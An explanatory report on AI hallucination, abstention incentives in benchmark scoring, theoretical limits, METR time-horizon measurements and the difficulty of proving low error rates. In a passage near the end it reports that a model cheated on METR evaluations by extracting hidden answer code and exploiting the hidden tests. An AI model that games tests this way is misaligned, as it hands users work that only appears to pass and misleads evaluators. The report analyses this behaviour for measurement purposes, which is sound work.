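The general formula holds for every model, but it guarantees errors only when *δ* is small. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. Its *δ* is close to 1 because it gives almost all its probability to a response that is rare in the training text, so the formula's minimum error rate falls to zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions they cover, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate.

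Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough to stop a base model from stating falsehoods. The model would learn how often people write the phrase, but a writer's ignorance of a birthday doesn't show whether the model has seen that birthday. The theorem about birthdays already allows for such statements in the training text, and its minimum error rate still applies.

Post-training can break the link by changing how often the model abstains. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely, and less closely afterwards. Poor calibration is usually a fault, but the bound concerns the probability that a model *generates* a statement, not its confidence that the statement is true. A model could correctly estimate that its best guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and so say "I don't know" every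 time. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated even though its *δ* would be large.

Search also means a model is no longer limited to the facts in its training text, since it can look up a birthday it has never seen. But a search may find nothing useful, and it doesn't help with a miscount. In those cases the model must again either guess or abstain.

### How scoring rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but most tests give it no credit for doing so. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, even a wild guess can raise the score but can't lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used this kind of scoring. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for abstaining, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing hallucinations.

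A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points, abstaining earns 0, and the model has a probability *p* of being right. Answering is worthwhile if

$$p - (1-p)\,L > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make answering pay only when confidence is above a threshold *t*, the tester sets *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3, because three chances in four of gaining 1 point exactly balance one chance in four of losing 3. (The 2025 paper prints this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

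In an invented example, two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The careful model abstains on the other 40, while the guesser answers those too and gets 10 of them right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Careful model | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | Above 50% | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | Above 75% | 60 | −20 |
| 9 | Above 90% | 60 | −200 |

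The same reversal occurs with real models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the company's GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) rescored eight older models on the same test with a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer. GPT-4o fell from second place to sixth. All eight scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

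Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when an error would do harm. In their 2026 paper, they tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree.

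Under ordinary scoring, the remedy reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer seeking the highest accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the remedy raised all four models' scores at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). The gain at a penalty of 0 is less impressive, because there the remedy chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. The remedy also used more computation than generating a single answer.

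The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they were still too confident after being told the penalty for an error.

This supports the claim that ordinary scoring discourages a useful remedy. It doesn't show how much of today's hallucination comes from benchmark scores, because the team compared finished models and didn't train any. Ravikumar also wants benchmarks to change, but accepts that several companies have already improved abstention through post-training without that change.

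### Questions that no program can always answer

Arguments from the theory of computation don't depend on training data. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will eventually stop. Suppose a system always answered this correctly. A programmer could then write a program that submits its own code to the system and does the opposite of the answer, running forever if the answer is "it stops" and stopping if the answer is "it runs forever". Either answer would then be wrong.

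The argument applies to any computer program, not just transformers. But it assumes that the system must answer every question "yes" or "no", that it always finishes, and that there are infinitely many possible questions. It proves only that at least one answer is wrong, and people might never ask that question.

Ravikumar describes a related theorem by Bastounis and colleagues about systems that answer consistently however a question is worded. If such a system always answers, it must hallucinate infinitely often on certain classes of problems, including one in basic arithmetic. Infinitely many errors can still be a vanishing share of infinitely many questions. Ravikumar doesn't apply the theorem directly to current models because he doesn't claim that they have the consistency it assumes.

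Neither result applies to a system that may say "I don't know", because it doesn't have to give a wrong answer. In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) asks how many questions such a system can still answer.

The main example is a formal theory of arithmetic, in which some statements are provable, some are disprovable and some are neither. Suppose a program always finishes, answers "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one, and may abstain on the rest. The set of statements it answers "yes" to would include every provable statement and no disprovable one, and a computer could decide whether any given statement is in the set. Logicians proved decades ago that no such set exists. So a program that always finishes and is never wrong must abstain on at least one statement that is provable or disprovable.

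A program could instead search through all possible proofs in order. It would eventually settle every statement that has a proof or disproof, but it would run forever on a statement with neither. A time limit would make it stop, but it would then abstain on statements whose proofs it had not yet reached.

Imamura claims no new theorem of computability and says that the result doesn't estimate how often real systems hallucinate. The paper's conclusion that guaranteed answers "may have to be sharply restricted" goes further than the proof, which shows only that they can't cover every provable and disprovable statement. For any finite list of questions with definite answers, a correct table of answers exists and a program could store it, even if nobody knows how to compile it. The theorem therefore sets no limit on the score a system could achieve on a particular test. It also doesn't apply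 to some subjects with infinitely many statements, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where a known algorithm can decide every statement.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. In principle, then, a model could be almost never wrong if it left some questions unanswered. Its usefulness would depend on whether it could decline the questions it would get wrong without declining most of the others.

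### Whether a model can tell what it doesn't know

Models have some internal information about which questions they can't answer, but their responses don't always reflect it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Just before a model wrote its first word, the researchers compared the model's highest score for a token that begins an answer with its highest score for one that begins an abstention, such as "Unsure".

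Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, this difference was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. On average, the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

The team traced the choice between answering and abstaining to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. Components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier trained on the activity of these components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate at making this choice than a method based on the models' own scores.

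Many of these questions had no definite answer, and others came with text that lacked the necessary information, so a model could detect the problem from the question or the text. Detecting it is harder when the question asks for an obscure birthday, because the question looks the same whether or not the model has seen the date.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested a model on questions that do have answers. Qwen3-14B proposed an answer to each of 2,000 trivia questions without using search, then estimated the probability that its answer was right. The team corrected these estimates using 500 other questions and compared them with estimates from a "selector", a copy of the model with an adapter trained on 8,000 answers labelled right or wrong. The system showed an answer only if its estimated probability of being right was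 above a required level.

| Required confidence | Source of the estimate | Questions answered | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Original model | 40% | 23.0% |
| 65% | Trained selector | 41% | 16.2% |
| 85% | Original model | 0.1% | 0 of 2 answers |
| 85% | Trained selector | 21% | 11.3% |

The selector helped at both levels. At 85%, the system answered a fifth of the questions with the selector and almost none without it. But an error rate of 11.3% is much too high for a system that is meant to be almost never wrong, and the improvement carried over poorly to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. There the selector answered only 9.5% of questions on average and got 43% of those wrong. It still scored better than the original model's estimates, but under the test's penalties, declining every question would have scored higher.

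Terven and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to teach the model itself when to abstain, but the results were inconclusive. One difficulty is that this training compares several responses to the same question. If none of them is an abstention, a larger penalty for answering lowers all their scores equally, so the comparison does not train the model to abstain.

### How often current models are wrong

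Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures recall of difficult facts in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The net score in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined, rather than the share of all its answers that are wrong.

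Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable has the highest accuracy, 68%. The published scores are enough to calculate an approximate breakdown for two of these models:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong among right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
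| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |

Fable gives more right answers, but Carbon makes less than a quarter as many errors. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score is not among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. Roughly 4% or more of its answers must therefore have been wrong, even though it is a leading model and very cautious. The error rate in everyday use is probably lower, because the company removed questions from the test that had become too easy.

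Models have improved quickly on the original version of the test. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the test launched in November 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro leading at 13. Artificial Analysis later listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 33 and then GPT-6 Astra at 44. These scores cannot be compared with those from version 1.1, which uses a different set of questions.

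Higher accuracy has not always meant fewer errors. GPT-5.5 once had the highest accuracy on the original test, 57%, but its net score of 20 implies that it got about 37% of the questions wrong. A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the original test, 1%, because it declined almost every question it couldn't answer correctly.

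These scores measure recall, so they don't show how the same models would do with a search engine. Search could help a lot. In the experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, giving a small model the right article raised its score on recent events from zero to 91%. But the model still made some mistakes when the article contained the answer.

Very low error rates are also hard to measure because the tests contain errors. Ravikumar cites a review that found mistakes in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, so a flawless model could lose marks on it. Automatic grading adds more errors. When Terven and colleagues reviewed 62 answers that their software had marked wrong, they judged 40 of them correct. They did not choose this sample to estimate the overall rate of grading errors, but it shows that a reported error may be the grader's mistake.

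### Whether reasoning training makes abstention worse

Reasoning training often rewards a correct final answer but doesn't reward declining to answer, so it could teach a model to answer when it should not. Ravikumar cites two studies that support this. AbstentionBench, which covers 20 sets of questions, found that reasoning training worsened abstention by 24% on average, including in subjects the training had covered. That average comes from only two pairs of models.

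In the other study, Yin and colleagues gave models requests that required a software tool they didn't have. Reinforcement learning on school maths problems made the models more likely to call a tool that wasn't available, although the training had involved no tools. Telling the models not to do this helped only slightly. Further training reduced the problem but also made the models less useful.

Ravikumar's own table of SimpleQA results includes evidence against a general rule. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview left 9.2% of the questions unanswered, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. The smaller o1-mini left 28.5% unanswered, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o mini. These pairs differ in more than their reasoning training, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. When GPT-5.5 was among the leading models, the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis reported was 17%, for a version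 of xAI's Grok 4.20, which is also a reasoning model.

The most likely explanation for the mixed results is that the effect depends on what the training rewards. If a developer scores only final answers to solvable problems, the model gets no practice at declining to answer. Adding unsolvable problems and rewarding the model for recognising them would provide that practice, although the inconclusive experiments by Terven and colleagues suggest that a better reward alone may not be enough.

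## How small error rates add up over long tasks

An assistant that repairs software may take hundreds of steps, and a single wrong one can spoil the result. Yann LeCun has argued that models that write one token at a time are therefore bound to fail on long outputs. If every step has the same small chance *e* of an error, the errors are independent, and nothing can undo them, the chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is

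$$P = (1-e)^n$$

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The arithmetic is correct, but both assumptions are doubtful.

Errors are not independent if some tasks suit a model much better than others. Suppose a model never errs on half of its tasks and gets 2% of the steps wrong on the other half. Its average accuracy is still 99% per step, but it would complete 57% of 100-step tasks, instead of the 37% expected if every step had the same 1% chance of error. Errors also cluster within a task, because one misunderstanding can cause ten wrong steps. When errors cluster, the same number of them affects fewer tasks.

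Many errors can also be undone. If a model notices and repairs nine errors in ten before they do any harm, its error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. This assumes that the repairs cause no new errors, but earlier experiments with self-review show that they often do. Over 1,000 steps, the success rate falls back to 37%, so repairing a fixed share of errors lengthens the tasks a model can complete, here by a factor of ten, but doesn't remove the limit. LeCun's argument still applies to the errors that a model fails to repair.

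### How METR measures long tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be before an AI agent fails at it too often. The length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

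$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the human time, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's predicted success rate is 50% when *t* = *h*, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve predicts 80% success. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

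*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. It found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. That ability to adapt is evidence against the assumption that errors can't be undone, at least on these tasks.

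But very few of these tasks are "punishing", as METR acknowledges in a caveat quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*. An agent that breaks a program in a test environment can usually try again, but one that pays the wrong supplier may not get the money back. An agent's horizon could be much shorter for work where mistakes are hard to undo.

### A half-life for AI agents

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for these curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

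$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Under this formula, the success rate would be 25% on a task twice as long as the half-life (the 50% horizon) and 80% on a task about 0.32 times as long, since log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32.

Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't fit this pattern. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Ord's formula then predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. The formula predicts a 94% success rate on 27-minute tasks, where the model succeeded 80% of the time, so it failed more than three times as often as predicted. On longer tasks, its success rate fell more slowly than a constant failure rate would imply. Its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, so its record 50% horizon doesn't show that it was more reliable on short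 tasks.

The 50% figure is uncertain, and METR considered its upper limit of over 20 hours to be noise from limited data. METR (2026) checked its modelling assumptions in March and suggested that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, but could not rule out a 50% increase. Even a 50% increase would put Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at only about 40 minutes.

### Extrapolating to 99%

The difference grows at higher reliability. The table extends three curves to a success rate of 99%. The Weibull curve, a standard formula in survival statistics, lets the failure rate change with the length of the task. The Weibull curve and METR's curve both pass through the two published horizons for Opus 4.5.

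| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| METR's curve | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Weibull curve | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.5 seconds |

The figures in the last column are calculated from fitted curves, not measured. METR's curve and the Weibull curve agree exactly at 50% and 80%, yet their 99% horizons differ by a factor of almost three. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could greatly change the result. If 2% of the shortest tasks were impossible to pass, no model could reach 99% at any length.

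The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian used data from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Within the flat range, a small change in success rate greatly changes the estimated horizon. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is near the upper end of that range, so extrapolating down to a few seconds means crossing the whole range.

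METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow about as fast as the ones it has measured, which have recently doubled about every four months. At that pace, a 99% horizon of 4 minutes would reach an hour in about 15 months, while one of 7 seconds would take three years. A confident forecast of near-flawless work on long tasks therefore depends heavily on horizons at very high reliability, which nobody has measured well.

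The growth rate seems more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

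### Whether agents fail less as a task goes on

Ord no longer assumes a constant failure rate. In 2026 he concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). If so, an agent that gets through the first hour of a task without failing would be less likely to fail in the second, perhaps because it has understood the problem by then.

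Zhao shows that the curves can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its overall success rate is 51% on one-hour tasks and 46% on two-hour tasks. If all the tasks had the same constant failure rate, success would have dropped from 51% to 26%. The overall failure rate appears to fall with length, even though the rate within each task is constant, because by two hours the agent has failed at nearly all the hard tasks and its remaining successes are almost all on easy ones.

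Running an agent several times on the same task can help separate these explanations. If the failure rate stays constant during a task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, since both require two hours of work without a failure. This holds even if tasks have different failure rates, as long as the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The rate of succeeding twice in a row at a given task length should then match the rate of succeeding once at double that length.

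Zhao applied this test to METR's data. For five leading models on the original set of tasks, the shift was smaller than a factor of two. Taken at face value, this result means that the failure rate rises as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's revised view. But human time may be a loose measure of difficulty, which could produce the same result. On METR's larger second set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. To settle the question, researchers would have to test agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

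### Succeeding every time

The probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task is called pass^k (spoken "pass hat *k*"). It is much stricter than pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If an agent has succeeded in *y* of *n* runs at a task, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{y}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For each task, passᵏ is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. An agent that succeeds in five of six runs has a pass⁴ of 5/15, or 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible groups of four leave out the failed run. The tester then averages the results over all tasks.

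Agents with the same ordinary success rate can have very different values of pass^k. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the others has a success rate and a pass^4 of 50%. If an agent instead has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt, its success rate is also 50%, but its pass^4 is about 6%. The first agent would be much more useful to a company, because the company could learn which tasks to give it.

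Whether a real agent succeeds depends partly on the task and partly on chance. On tasks that take people from 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites figures from Nguyen and Fithian which show that, across METR's data, all of a model's runs on a given task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

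Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the 50% horizon for four successes out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. With a constant failure rate, it would have been four times shorter. An agent with an ordinary horizon of four hours would thus succeed four times in a row half the time on tasks of about 1 hour 40 minutes. This is better than if errors were independent, as LeCun assumes, but it also means that retrying a failed task will often not help.

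In everyday use, *k* can be large. If days are independent, an agent with a 99% chance of completing a daily job correctly has an 8% chance of getting through 250 working days without a failure. To raise that to 90%, it would need about a 99.96% chance of completing each day's job correctly.

### Where the horizon tests run out

METR's method needs tasks that a model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes, but METR has few tasks that the best models usually fail. In January 2026, it expanded its set to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the next month, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that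 measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

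| How METR scored the cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

Excluding the runs in which the model cheated removed all the data for several long tasks, which most affect the estimate of a horizon this long. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR did not think the model was far ahead of its competitors.

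Scoring every attempt to cheat as a failure is the right choice for measuring reliability, because a user who asks for a working program and gets one that only passes the tests has received a wrong answer that is unusually hard to notice. The same scoring may understate what the model is able to do, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating.

METR published a further update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When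 METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Such tasks are closer to much of the work people do, but an error rate on them depends on who judges the results.

### Success rates in real work

An update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's coding agents complete its own researchers' tasks without help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If the longer tasks take about twice as long as the shorter ones, a constant failure rate would predict 21% success on the longer tasks in October (the square of 46%), compared with the estimated 35%. As with Opus 4.5, success fell more slowly with task length than Ord's original formula predicts.

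Success rates varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. An average horizon is therefore a poor predictor of whether an agent will do a particular job reliably.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used company data to estimate 80% horizons for real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tasks and a general index of AI ability were 33 and 41 times as long. The OpenAI figure is rough because Naam adjusted it upward to account for unclear requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's testers see each problem for the first time, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the work might finish up to ten times faster. Even divided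 by ten, the horizons based on METR's tasks would still be three or four times as long as those from real work.

These figures fall far short of near-perfect accuracy, since an agent that succeeds at 80% of 16-minute jobs fails at one in five.

### What it costs to show that errors are rare

A developer who wants to show that a system's error rate is below one in a thousand needs the 3,000 or so error-free trials mentioned earlier. The number comes from a short calculation. A system with an error rate of exactly *e* has a probability of (1 − *e*)ⁿ of passing *n* independent trials without an error. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%:

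$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-e)} \approx \frac{3}{e}$$

With *e* = 0.001, this gives 2,995 trials, all of them correct. A single error raises the requirement to about 4,740 trials, and two errors to about 6,300. The number of trials needed is roughly inversely proportional to *e*, so showing that the error rate is below one in a million would require about 3 million trials without an error.

A system much better than the standard can still fail the test. If its true error rate is one in ten thousand, it has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 2,995 trials. The developer would then have to continue testing, and should decide before starting how many trials to run, because stopping as soon as the result looks good would make the claimed confidence too high.

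Tests of this size are practical for short questions but not for long tasks. A person attempting 3,000 eight-hour tasks once each would need 24,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work. Repeating a smaller set of tasks doesn't solve the problem, because runs on the same task tend to have the same outcome. In the worst case, six perfect runs on each of 500 tasks provide only as much evidence as 500 independent trials, which would support an error rate below 0.6%.

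Tests of the newest models are often much smaller. For its preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had access for ten business days and used five tasks. The tasks were meant to test whether the model could greatly speed up AI research, not how often it makes mistakes. Even a perfect score on five pass-or-fail tasks would show with 95% confidence only that a model's success rate was above about 55%.

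### When the answer key is wrong

Faulty questions, like those in MMLU, can make even a large test useless for measuring very low error rates. They are even more common in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of software repairs. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems (27.6%) that models often failed. According to The Decoder's February 2026 report on the audit, at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

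The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the published solution can pass a faulty test that a correct new solution would fail. A near-perfect score could therefore be evidence of memory instead of reliability.

Such problems affect even mathematics, where answers are definite. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI released a corrected version of its advanced maths benchmark, FrontierMath, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. GPT-6 Astra has scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, which now has 43 problems. Even a perfect score on that tier would show, with 95% confidence, only that a model's error rate on similar problems was below about 7%.

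Reviewers can find many faults in a test by examining the questions that strong models get wrong. This reveals correct answers that the test rejects, but not wrong answers that it accepts. If a model and the person who wrote the answer key share a misconception, the test will mark the model's wrong answer as correct. To find such cases, experts would also have to check a sample of the answers marked as correct.
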